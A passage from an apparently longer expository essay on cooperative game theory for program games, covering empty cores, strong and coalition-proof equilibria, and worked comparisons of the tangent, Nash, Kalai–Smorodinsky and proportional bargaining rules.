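The problem doesn't depend on side payments. Two players who couldn't pay each other could toss a coin to decide which of them to nominate, and each would still average $150. An example in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* has the same circular structure with fixed payoffs. If x and y team up, x gets 2 and y gets 1. If y and z team up, y gets 2 and z gets 1, and if z and x team up, z gets 2 and x gets 1. Whichever pair forms, the partner who gets 1 can get 2 by joining the player who was left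 out, who would then get 1 instead of nothing. The core of this game is empty with or without transfers.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test for games with money in the 1960s. Imagine that each player divides a day among the coalitions they belong to, and that a coalition that works for half the day earns half its security value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable lets the players earn more in total than they can as one group. In the vote, each player can spend half the day with each of the others. The three pairs then earn $150 each, for a total of $450, which is more than the $300 the whole group can earn. In Ray's version of the three-player case, each pair can guarantee a and the whole group b, and the core is non-empty only if b is at least 3a/2. The vote would therefore have a non-empty core if a unanimous nomination won $300 and a majority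 of two won only $200.

### One deviator or several

Part of Slepnev's claim for Freaky Fairness holds. Three copies form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches programs alone gets nothing in the vote instead of $100. But they do not form a strong equilibrium, which Aumann (1960) defines in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* as a combination of strategies in which no coalition can make all its members better off by switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. When players can share money, a coalition only needs to raise its total, because it can divide the increase so that every member gains. For this reason, *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), a study of how contracts could produce strong equilibria in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, defines strong equilibrium by a coalition's total payoff.

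In the exchange that followed the counterexample, benelliott showed that no other program could do better. In any game with money and an empty core, whatever programs the players submit, some coalition gets less than its security value, because otherwise the payments would be in the core. Its members can all switch to programs that play the moves guaranteeing that value and share the proceeds so that each of them gains. The guarantee holds whatever the outsiders do, even if their programs read the new code, provided they can't see the coalition's private coin tosses. No combination of programs is therefore a strong equilibrium. At first benelliott described this as a lack of Nash equilibria, until another reader pointed out that ordinary Nash equilibria, of which there are infinitely many, still exist.

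*Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010) had already proved a similar result for games in which players split the cost of something they all use. In these games, a strong equilibrium can exist only if the matching coalitional game has a non-empty core. Repeating a game does not guarantee a strong equilibrium either. Aumann calls an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the outsiders can keep its members from all doing better, and he proved that the strong equilibria of an endlessly repeated game give exactly the acceptable payoffs. Some games have no acceptable payoffs, and the vote is one of them because a single outsider cannot stop two players from taking the prize.

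How much this matters depends on whether the programmers can talk privately. If they can't, two of them are unlikely to write matching programs that exclude the third, and an ordinary equilibrium may be enough. If they can, each has to worry that the other two are already talking.

A secret deal might also be too fragile to matter, because a conspirator could betray it. Coalition-proof equilibrium, a weaker concept that economists use for this problem, counts only deviations that would themselves survive further deviations by some of the conspirators. But players 1 and 2 can protect their deal with a copy check of their own. If player 1 then goes back to Freaky Fairness, player 1 can get at most an equal share of the same $300 with player 3, which is again $150. So the deal holds, at least if copies that punish an outsider split the prize evenly.

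*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992) analyzes open negotiation among three players. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its payoff, the other members accept or reject in turn, and anyone who rejects makes the next proposal. If the core is empty and players' offers don't depend on the history of the talks, only a two-player coalition can form in a coalition-proof equilibrium. Its members' payoffs come from the only set of three demands, one per player, that every pair can exactly meet. In the vote, each player demands $150. Two of them get it and the third gets nothing, and the players' positions in the game don't determine who is left out.

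### Where a safe division exists

In games with a nonempty core, benelliott repairs Slepnev's proof by having the copies implement a division from the core instead of the Shapley value. Every coalition then gets at least its security value, and step 4 keeps it from getting more by leaving. benelliott calls these games "nice" and the others "nasty".

In a two-player game with money, the players can guarantee at least as much together as apart, so some division always gives each of them their security value. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because either player alone will abandon mutual cooperation and both together will abandon mutual defection. If Alice and Bob use programs that check whether they are copies of each other, they can make mutual cooperation a strong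 equilibrium even without payments.

Freaky Fairness also works as written in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group inside it. Ray's example is people paying for a public good that they all enjoy in full. In such games, the payments from every order of joining lie in the core, and so does their average, the Shapley value.

The glove game is nice but not convex. Lena and Rob can sell a pair for $300 without Rita, so any division in the core must give the two of them all $300 and Rita nothing. Lena and Rita can do the same without Rob, so he must get nothing either. The core therefore contains only one division, $300 for Lena and zero for the other two. The Shapley value gives Lena and Rob only $250 between them, so they could do better by leaving and taking, say, $225 and $75. The repaired program prevents this by paying Lena everything.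 Even with 1,000 right gloves and 999 left ones, the core still gives the owners of right gloves nothing.

In some other games, the core contains many divisions. *The Core*, a lecture by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which four parties vote on how to divide $100 million, and a motion needs an 80% majority. To pass, it needs the votes of A, B and at least one of C and D. Because nothing passes without both A and B, every division of the full sum between those two is in the core, even one that gives everything to A or everything to B.

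If the only danger is one player changing programs, Slepnev's separation works well in these games. Programs could enforce any division of the $300 among the three voters in which nobody pays in, and a fairness rule could choose any of these divisions. Once players can leave in groups, the rule can still determine how A and B split the $100 million, but not how the glove owners divide their money, and no division in the vote is safe. The conflict remains even when players can divide money, because anyone who thinks that Rob and Rita deserve something for their gloves has to accept a division that Lena and one of them can profitably break. This problem isn't unique to the Shapley value. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a formal study of compromise among many agents, shows that Nash's bargaining rule can also choose an outcome outside the core when the core isn't empty.

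Strong equilibria often don't exist, so Liu and colleagues suggest settling for less than full stability. They look for the outcome that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. For the $300 prize, that outcome is the equal split. Two players who leave it gain $50 each, and under any other division some pair could gain more. Three copies of Freaky Fairness would therefore keep to the equal split if arranging a secret deal cost each player in it more than $50.

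## The same dilemma under the tangent, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules

Without money, Alice and Bob can't settle their unequal Prisoner's Dilemma by taking $4.50 each. They have to pick a point on the frontier, which runs from (0, 8) through mutual cooperation at (3, 6) to (5, 0), and programs can enforce only the points between (2, 6.67) and (4.33, 2). The frontier bends at (3, 6), so the rate of exchange depends on the direction they move from there. Moving up, Alice gives up 3 units for every 2 Bob gains, and moving down, Bob gives up 3 for every 1 Alice gains.

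Under all three rules in this section, rescaling either player's utilities doesn't change the outcome. The rules still lead to different outcomes, and in this game the difference is worth up to 1.2 units to Bob.

### Slepnev's tangent line

In 2009, Slepnev proposed giving each player a weight, multiplying the payoffs by the weights, and choosing the outcome with the largest total. On a graph, the weights set the slope of a straight line, which slides towards the feasible set until it touches the frontier.

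The weights are hard to choose because equal weights would make the outcome depend on arbitrary units. If Alice's numbers double, her weight has to halve to keep the chosen outcome the same. Slepnev therefore set each player's weight to one divided by the range of that player's payoffs on the Pareto frontier. Using the range across the whole feasible set would also adjust for units, but an outcome that is terrible for Alice and useless to Bob would then stretch her range and shrink her weight, even though nobody would ever choose it.

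Alice's payoffs on the frontier run from 0 to 5 and Bob's from 0 to 8, so their weights are 1/5 and 1/8. The corners of the frontier then have these totals:

- (0, 8): 0 + 1 = 1
- (3, 6): 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35
- (5, 0): 1 + 0 = 1

Mutual cooperation wins, and no lottery can beat it, because a lottery's total is an average of its outcomes' totals. Slepnev admitted that he had no axioms behind the rule, but it sounded natural to him and worked in the small games he had tried. He also knew that it sometimes gives no answer. For example, when two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, the frontier is a straight line, so every division has the same total.

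### A frontier that is almost flat

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, objected that the rule is very unstable when the frontier is almost straight. Suppose its corners are (0, 10), (1.1, 9), (9, 1.1) and (10, 0). Both players have a range of 10, so the two middle corners tie. If the first player's 9 rises to 9.01, the rule selects (9.01, 1.1). If the second player's 9 rises to 9.01 instead, it selects (1.1, 9.01). Two programs whose payoff estimates differed by only 0.01 could therefore aim for opposite outcomes.

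Nesov suggested rescaling the utilities so that the frontier just fits inside a square, then choosing the point where the square's diagonal crosses the frontier. For Alice and Bob, that point is about (3.26, 5.22). Slepnev replied that this rule is unstable too, because a tiny change in payoffs can make the frontier much longer. For example, suppose one outcome gives both players 1, and another gives the first player 0 and the second player 1. The frontier is the single point (1, 1). If the second player's payoff at that point falls to 0.99, the frontier becomes a line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.99). The rule then picks the midpoint of that line, and the first player's payoff drops from 1 to 0.5.

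### Alice walks out

Both versions failed because of Wei Dai's objection about a player who can leave. Suppose now that Alice can walk out, which gives her 4 and Bob 0 whatever Bob does.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice walks out** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The frontier, ranges and weights stay the same, so the tangent rule still chooses (3, 6). But no program can now limit Alice to 3.

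The same argument works against any rule that depends only on the frontier. Whenever the rule gives a player less than their maximum, we can add an action that gives that player slightly more than the rule does, without changing the frontier. Slepnev gave up the approach.

Other ways of scaling utilities before adding them can fail in the same way. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which two players get (0, 0) if each does what is best for themselves. If they scale their utilities to have equal variance and maximise the total, they get (−1, 3), so the first player would have done better with no deal.

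Economists always include a disagreement point when they describe a bargaining problem, as a later commenter pointed out. But they have more than one rule that uses this point, and the rules give different answers. This counts against the commenter's claim that fairness between two fully informed players had been a solved problem since 1953.

### Maximising the product of the gains

Nash's rule chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. For now, we assume that point is mutual defection at (2, 2), which Alice and Bob get if their programs fail to match.

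At (3, 6), Alice gains 1 and Bob gains 4, so the product of their gains is 4. Raising Alice's payoff by 0.1 lowers Bob's by 0.3. Her gain rises by 10% and his falls by only 7.5%, so the product rises. It keeps rising until the two percentages are equal, at about (3.17, 5.5), where the gains are 1.17 and 3.5 and the product is 4.08. If Alice's payoff is x, Bob's payoff on this part of the frontier is 15 − 3x, so the product is (x − 2)(13 − 3x), which is largest at exactly x = 19/6. The programs can reach this outcome if Bob's always cooperates and Alice's defects one time in twelve.

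If Alice can walk out, the disagreement point becomes (4, 0), because without an agreement Bob does best to defect and Alice then does best to leave. Nash's rule now maximizes the product (x − 4)(15 − 3x), which gives (4.5, 1.5). Bob's payoff falls from 5.5 to 1.5 because of an action that Alice never takes under the agreement. Nash's rule answers Dai's objection, since the product would be zero if either player gained nothing. But it assumes that the outcome after failed talks is fixed, and the players might instead choose that outcome as a threat.

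Nash arrived at the product by listing conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- **Efficiency.** The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the players swap places, they gain equally.
- **Rescaling.** Changing the units of a player's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes become unavailable, but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

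He defended the last condition by supposing that two people agree some outcome would be fair given everything they could do. They should be willing to promise not to attempt anything outside a smaller set that contains that outcome. Once they have promised, they face the smaller problem, and the same outcome should be fair there.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. Nash's proof is short, and we can follow it with Alice and Bob's numbers.

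1. Rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Here, we subtract 2 from each payoff, then divide Alice's by 7/6 and Bob's by 7/2. Mutual cooperation becomes (0.86, 1.14) and (5, 0) becomes (2.57, −0.57). In both cases the payoffs add up to 2.
2. No feasible outcome has a total above 2. If one did, a lottery that mostly gave (1, 1) but occasionally gave that outcome would have a product greater than 1, and (1, 1) wouldn't be the maximum.
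3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that treats the players symmetrically and has one side along the line of totals equal to 2. If every point of the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1).
4. Shrink the square back to the real feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule still chooses it. Undoing the rescaling gives (3.17, 5.5).

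Nash intended the symmetry condition to express equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that without it the other conditions also allow weighted versions of the rule, in which each gain is raised to an exponent that represents the player's bargaining power. If Bob's bargaining power is twice Alice's, the weighted rule chooses (3, 6). So someone who favors mutual cooperation can defend it with the weighted rule, but would have to explain why Bob should get twice Alice's weight.

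### Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement

Critics attack the independence of irrelevant alternatives condition most. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three conditions and replaces this one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than without a deal.

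The best such agreement for Alice gives her 4.33, a gain of 2.33, and the best for Bob gives him 6.67, a gain of 4.67. They can each have 60% of these gains, which puts them at (3.4, 4.8), with Alice's program defecting one time in five. This outcome is the point where the frontier crosses the line from (2, 2) to (4.33, 6.67). Howard Raiffa proposed this rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle disputes, and Kalai and Smorodinsky later supplied the axioms.

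When Alice can walk out, the rule chooses (4.5, 1.5), as Nash's does. The only agreements that still beat (4, 0) for both players lie below a straight stretch of frontier from (4, 3) to (5, 0). Rescaling makes that problem symmetric, so the three conditions the rules share are enough to select the midpoint. The rules can differ only when the frontier above the disagreement point isn't a single straight line.

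The replacement condition is monotonicity. Suppose new outcomes become available, and the other player's largest possible gain stays the same. Then you shouldn't end up with less. Nash's rule violates this, as Kalai and Smorodinsky showed with two problems whose disagreement point is (0, 0):

| Frontier | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
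| (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) |

In the second problem, player 2 has better options at every positive payoff for player 1. If player 1 gets 0.9, for instance, player 2 can get 0.73 instead of 0.3. Neither player's best possible payoff has changed, yet Nash's rule cuts player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7, because raising player 1's payoff all the way to 1 now lowers player 2's so little that the product keeps growing. Player 2 can fairly complain about getting less because their own options improved.

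The proof that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies the new list is close to Nash's proof in reverse. Nash starts from a symmetric problem that is too large and removes outcomes, while Kalai and Smorodinsky start from one that is too small and add them. We first rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each player's best payoff is 1. For Alice and Bob, the rule's outcome is then (0.6, 0.6). In the small symmetric problem that contains only (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and the lotteries among them, efficiency and symmetry select (0.6, 0.6). We then add the rest of the real feasible set. The best payoffs are still 1, so by monotonicity neither player can lose. Since (0.6, 0.6) is on the real frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the outcome stays at (0.6, 0.6).

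The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has a weakness. Suppose the platform that runs the programs blocks the outcome (0, 8), so that Bob can never defect while Alice cooperates. Nash's rule stays at (3.17, 5.5), but Bob's largest possible gain drops from 4.67 to 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to about (3.48, 4.55). Bob loses a quarter of a unit because the platform blocked an outcome that neither rule would have chosen. This looks arbitrary if a fair deal depends only on the deals that remain, but less so if a player's claim rests partly on what they could reasonably have hoped for.

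### A third player breaks the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Nash's rule extends to any number of players by maximizing the product of all their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is harder to extend, as Roth (1979) showed in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* with a game that we can describe as a choice between two concerts.

Player 1 enjoys only the first concert, player 2 enjoys only the second, and player 3 enjoys both. The payoffs are (1, 0, 1) for the first concert, (0, 1, 1) for the second and (0, 0, 0) for staying at home. Each player's best payoff is 1, so the rule requires equal payoffs. But player 3 always gets as much as the other two put together, so all three payoffs can be equal only if they are zero. The rule therefore selects staying at home, even though tossing a coin between the concerts would give (1/2, 1/2, 1) and make all three better off.

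If player 3 could throw away enjoyment, the rule would choose (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which wastes half of player 3's payoff and helps nobody. No other rule can keep all the original conditions either, because with three or more players no rule can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic. Consider a larger problem in which the players can reach any payoffs between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2. It is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule gives each player 2/3. It contains the concert problem, and everyone's best payoff is still 1, so monotonicity requires that nobody get less than in the concert problem. But every efficient outcome of the concert problem gives player 3 a payoff of 1, so player 3 would drop from 1 to 2/3.

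Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) repaired the rule by requiring monotonicity only between certain comparable problems. The new rule first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the concert game, it stops at 1/2 for players 1 and 2 and then raises player 3 to 1. Nash's rule gives the same outcome.

There is another argument for Nash's rule in larger groups. Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that a stability condition can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. The condition is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate under the same rule, they should get the same payoffs as before. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes this condition as very appealing. It is also useful in practice for programs, because a subgroup that reopens the deal under the same rule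 has nothing to change.

### How much the choice of rule matters

The three rules give these outcomes for Alice and Bob:

| Rule | Mutual defection if talks fail | Alice can walk out |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | (3, 6) | (3, 6), which Alice refuses |
| Nash | (3.17, 5.5) | (4.5, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3.4, 4.8) | (4.5, 1.5) |

The order in the first column follows from a general result about relative utilitarianism, a close relative of the tangent rule. Relative utilitarianism sets each player's disagreement payoff to 0 and best payoff to 1, then maximises the sum, and it also chooses (3, 6) here. Rachmilevitch (2015) notes in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* that in every two-player problem, Nash's outcome lies between the relative utilitarian outcome and the Kalai–Smorodinsky one.

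*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) compares the rules by how far apart their outcomes can be, rather than by their axioms. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes is about 0.37. It occurs when player 2 can get their best payoff while player 1 gets half of theirs. Nash's rule then gives (0.5, 1) and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives (0.67, 0.67). Alice and Bob's two outcomes are only 0.18 apart.

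Another of Raiffa's rules usually gives an outcome in between. The players move from the disagreement point in tiny steps, and each step divides the gain in proportion to the most that each could still get. The result is about (0.6, 0.8) in Steinerberger's extreme case and about (3.28, 5.15) for Alice and Bob.

Relative utilitarianism can be much further from the other rules, for the reason Nesov gave. Steinerberger takes a problem in which the players can reach (1, 0), (0, 1) and the lotteries between them, then adds the outcome (1, ε) for a tiny ε. The new outcome has the largest sum, so relative utilitarianism gives player 1 everything and player 2 almost nothing, while the other rules stay close to (1/2, 1/2). As ε shrinks, the distance between relative utilitarianism's outcome and theirs approaches 0.71, nearly twice the largest gap between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

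In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) nevertheless defends relative utilitarianism, arguing that a group's decision should be as rational as a single person's. Nash's rule selects a lottery between (3, 6) and (5, 0) for Alice and Bob, but someone who follows the standard axioms of expected utility can't rank a lottery above both of its possible results, because its value is an average of theirs. Similarly, if an arbitrator has one indivisible item and two equally deserving claimants, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's require a coin toss rather than letting the arbitrator simply give the item to one of them. Peitler requires that the option to randomise never make the group strictly better off, and shows that this requirement and other standard conditions lead to relative utilitarianism.

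Most people would toss the coin. Peitler suggests that they value it for reasons outside the problem, such as the feeling of fair treatment or protection against a biased arbitrator. A coin tossed in secret gives the loser neither. These reasons explain part of the coin's appeal, but the argument assumes that Alice and Bob should act like one person with one set of preferences, when they are two people who need a deal that both will sign. The assumption also doesn't settle which deal to choose when Alice can walk out. Every point from (4, 3) to (5, 0) then has the same normalised sum, so relative utilitarianism accepts them all, including (5, 0), where Bob gets no more than he would if Alice left. Peitler regards tie-breaking as a separate matter, but programs can't leave it open because both need the same target.

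### Does any axiom give a program a reason?

Programs can enforce all three outcomes in the original game. Alice prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob prefers the tangent rule, and each can cite respectable axioms. But independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity both compare a rule's choices in two problems, and Alice and Bob have only one. A rule can choose any efficient outcome in their game and still satisfy either condition, as long as it chooses suitably in other problems. A program's author who cares only about the payoff from this game has no reason to care what the rule would choose in another.

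The axioms matter more when players can change the problem before the programs run. Under Nash's rule, player 2 in the second of Kalai and Smorodinsky's problems would gain by destroying options until only the first problem remained. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alice would gain by getting (0, 8) blocked. Each axiom removes only one of these two incentives.

Players can also tamper with the disagreement point. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* derives the rule from a condition under which a player with a better outside option must get strictly more. Nash's rule can violate this condition where the frontier bends. If mutual defection gave Alice 1 instead of 2, Nash's rule would choose (3, 6), and raising her disagreement payoff from 1 to 1.5 would not change that. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same increase would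 raise her payoff from 3.17 to 3.28. It is doubtful that this counts in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's favor, since it gives her a reason to spend effort on an alternative she won't use. Away from the bend, Nash's rule can reward such effort more. Raising Alice's disagreement payoff from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.25 to her payoff under Nash's rule and about 0.13 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects against an author who misstates a player's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, where the candidate wants a high tariff. If both sides are indifferent to risk, both rules choose 0.5. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule lowers the tariff to 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 0.38. A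 candidate that dislikes risk can therefore get a higher tariff by pretending to be indifferent to it. Rescaling utilities doesn't prevent this, because taking a square root isn't a change of units.

Some bargaining rules ignore any change to the payoffs that preserves the order of each player's preferences. Lloyd Shapley found in 1969 that, with two players and a continuous range of outcomes, every such rule based only on payoffs either lets one player dictate or always chooses disagreement. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this result by using more than payoffs. Its mediator learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to move the joint decision, and adjusts the decision step by step. The final decision doesn't depend on how strongly the agents say they feel. But the method requires a decision that can vary smoothly,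 and an agent could presumably still misreport the direction.

In 1986, Eric van Damme came closer to giving a strategic reason for one of the rules. In his game, each player names a bargaining rule and demands what it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, every outcome that gives a player more than they demanded is removed, and both rules are applied again to what is left. Suppose Alice names Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob names Nash. Alice demands 3.4 and Bob demands 5.5, which they can't both have. Nash's outcome, (3.17, 5.5), is still available after the first round of removals, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives Bob's demand stays at 5.5. Alice's largest possible gain has shrunk, so her demand falls to 3.27, then to 3.22 and 3.19 in later rounds, and the players end up at Nash's outcome. If both players had named Kalai–Smorodinsky, Bob would have got 4.8 and could have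 done better by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash's.

Under van Damme's procedure, a rule that satisfies this axiom does prevail, because its choice stays the same when outcomes it didn't choose are removed. But that result depends on the procedure. Hervé Moulin designed one that leads players to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and Peitler has one that leads to relative utilitarian outcomes. Nash's rule has the broadest support from such procedures. For example, two patient players who take turns making offers also reach its outcome. Still, a program game has no built-in procedure for resolving incompatible demands, so the programs' authors would have to agree on one first.

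Authors who can't talk beforehand have a more modest reason to care about axioms. They need to guess the same rule, and a rule that follows from a few plausible conditions is easier to guess. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests Nash's rule as such a focal point, partly because it is already prominent. Its prominence is evidence of what authors have read more than of what is fair, and Steinerberger cites an experiment in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Still, Alice and Bob each have more to lose from failing to match than from accepting Nash's rule. Alice gives up 0.23 under Nash's rule compared with the rule she likes best, and Bob gives up 0.5. If their programs fail to match, she loses 1.17 compared with Nash's outcome and he loses 3.5.

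## Kalai's proportional rule and the exchange rate between utilities

The three rules that Alice and Bob have tried so far lead to the same outcome whatever units they use for their utilities. Ehud Kalai dropped that condition in his 1977 paper *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. His proportional rule picks the outcome d + εp, where d is the disagreement point, p is a list of positive numbers, one per player, and ε is as large as the feasible set allows. The list p stays the same in every problem, so the players' gains are always in the same ratio. If the numbers in p are all equal, everyone gains the same amount, and economists call the rule egalitarian.

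Equal gains from mutual defection at (2, 2) take Alice and Bob to (3.75, 3.75), where Bob's program always cooperates and Alice's defects three times in eight. Halving all of Bob's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but equal gains then lead to (3.4, 4.8) in the old units. Bob does better because each of his new units equals two old ones, and his gain in new units must match Alice's gain in hers.

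More generally, suppose r of Bob's original units count as one of Alice's. For r up to 4, Alice gains 7/(3 + r) and Bob gains r times as much.

| Bob's units per unit of Alice's | Alice | Bob | Rule with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| 3 | 3.17 | 5.5 | Nash |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Tangent |

Still higher rates move the outcome along the other edge of the frontier, towards (2, 6.67). Every enforceable frontier point between the two ends corresponds to exactly one rate, so whoever sets the rate also sets the outcome. The proportional rule then applies the same rate to every other game the two play.

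### Two axioms about growing opportunities

Kalai used two conditions that the earlier rules don't meet:

- **Monotonicity.** If new outcomes become available and the disagreement point stays the same, nobody ends up with less.
- **Step-by-step negotiation.** The players can first solve a smaller problem and then use its solution as the disagreement point for the full one. They end up where they would have been if they had solved the full problem at once.

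Unlike Kalai and Smorodinsky's version of monotonicity, this one applies even when the other player's largest possible gain changes.

Kıbrıs gives a short proof of the egalitarian case for two players. Besides monotonicity, it needs symmetry, a weak form of efficiency (no other outcome makes both players better off), and the condition that adding a constant to a player's utility adds the same constant to the result. With Alice and Bob's numbers, it goes like this:

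1. Subtract 2 from every payoff, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and equal gains give (1.75, 1.75).
2. Imagine that the players can reach only the square with opposite corners at those two points. This problem is symmetric, so they must gain equally, and weak efficiency takes them to the far corner.
3. Add the rest of the real feasible set. By monotonicity, neither player can fall below 1.75. The corner is on the real frontier, so neither can rise above 1.75 without pushing the other below it. The outcome therefore stays at (1.75, 1.75).

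Without symmetry, the ratio can be anything, but it must still be the same in every problem. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, derives this from bargaining in steps. Suppose the rule picks the point p when the players' gains can add up to at most 1. If the gains can add up to 2, the players can first solve the smaller problem and move to p. The remaining possible gains form the smaller problem again, so the players gain another p and finish at 2p. Similar steps show that the solution lies in the same direction for every other total. For feasible sets of other shapes, the proof uses rectangles whose far corners lie in that direction, much as Kıbrıs uses the square.

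*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) states another version of the theorem, which Alvin Roth improved in 1979. This version includes both independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected, and their own monotonicity condition. The proportional rules satisfy both of these disputed axioms, so Alice and Bob could have both if they accepted an exchange rate between their utilities. Multiplying both players' utilities by the same factor would still leave the outcome unchanged, although rescaling only one player's would change it.

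The rule also gives up some efficiency. Suppose Alice can gain up to 1 and Bob up to 2, and neither gain limits the other. Equal gains stop at (1, 1), although Bob could gain another unit without reducing Alice's gain. Modifying the rule to let him take that unit fixes the inefficiency but makes the rule as unstable as the tangent rule. If Alice could gain 1.02 when Bob gains nothing, the frontier would slope slightly, from (1, 2) to (1.02, 0). Equal gains would then give each about 1.01 with nothing left over for Bob, so a change of 0.02 in Alice's maximum gain would reduce his gain by almost a full unit. Rachmilevitch points out that the modified rule violates both continuity and the step-by-step axiom.

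### When a deal comes in stages

Suppose the platform that runs Alice's and Bob's programs at first lets only one of them cooperate at a time, so the frontier is a straight line from (0, 8) to (5, 0). The players make a deal, and then the platform lifts the restriction. They negotiate again over the full game, with the first deal as their fallback.

| Rule | First deal | After renegotiation | If they had waited |
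|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | (3.08, 3.08) | (3.75, 3.75) | (3.75, 3.75) |
| Nash | (2.88, 3.4) | (3.37, 4.89) | (3.17, 5.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2.88, 3.4) | (3.40, 4.81) | (3.40, 4.80) |

Under Nash's rule, the early deal raises Alice's final payoff by 0.2 and lowers Bob's by 0.6, so he would rather wait. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome barely changes here, but a different first stage can change it more. If the platform first blocks (0, 8), Alice gets 3.48. That deal is already on the full frontier, so she keeps it when the block ends. Under equal gains, the order of negotiations doesn't affect either player's payoff, so their programs don't need to agree on an order.

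Rachmilevitch derives the proportional rules from a related advantage. Suppose the players don't know whether the platform will ever lift the restriction, and they worry that talks could collapse before they find out. Under equal gains, they can sign an interim contract that guarantees them (3, 3) if talks collapse. This improves on (2, 2) and leaves the final deal the same whether or not the restriction is lifted. Under Nash's rule, any improved fallback would change at least one of the two possible final deals, so one player may refuse to sign.

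Monotonicity also means that an author who discovers a new joint strategy can't lose by revealing it, whereas under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule Alice would prefer that nobody noticed (0, 8). But this holds only if the new option doesn't change the disagreement point. If Alice gains the ability to walk out, the disagreement point becomes (4, 0), and equal gains give (4.75, 0.75). Bob's payoff drops from 3.75 to 0.75, less than the 1.5 he gets under Nash's rule.

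### Rates taken from the game

An author who wants these properties still has to choose an exchange rate. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of utility numbers. In the first, the numbers have no meaning beyond the preferences they represent, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules assume no more than this. In the second, which the egalitarian rule assumes, they measure willingness to pay. Alice and Bob cannot pay each other, so they need another way to set the rate.

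One candidate for the exchange rate is the slope of the frontier. In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) study players who settle a series of issues in a known order, so that the feasible set grows over time. They consider Kalai's step-by-step axiom very strong because the final deal has to be the same for every possible first stage. Their own axiom requires consistency only along the given agenda. At each moment, the players split the next small gain equally, measured at the rate at which they can currently trade payoff along the frontier. If Alice and Bob's stakes grow steadily from nothing to full size, that rate stays at three of Bob's units to one of Alice's, and they finish at Nash's outcome.

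O'Neill and colleagues prove that the path depends only on how each player ranks outcomes, so squaring a player's utilities would not change it, provided they are positive. Shapley showed in 1969 that no reasonable rule has this property for a single two-player problem, but an agenda contains more information. The drawback is that a different agenda can lead to a different deal, so the players may quarrel about the agenda instead.

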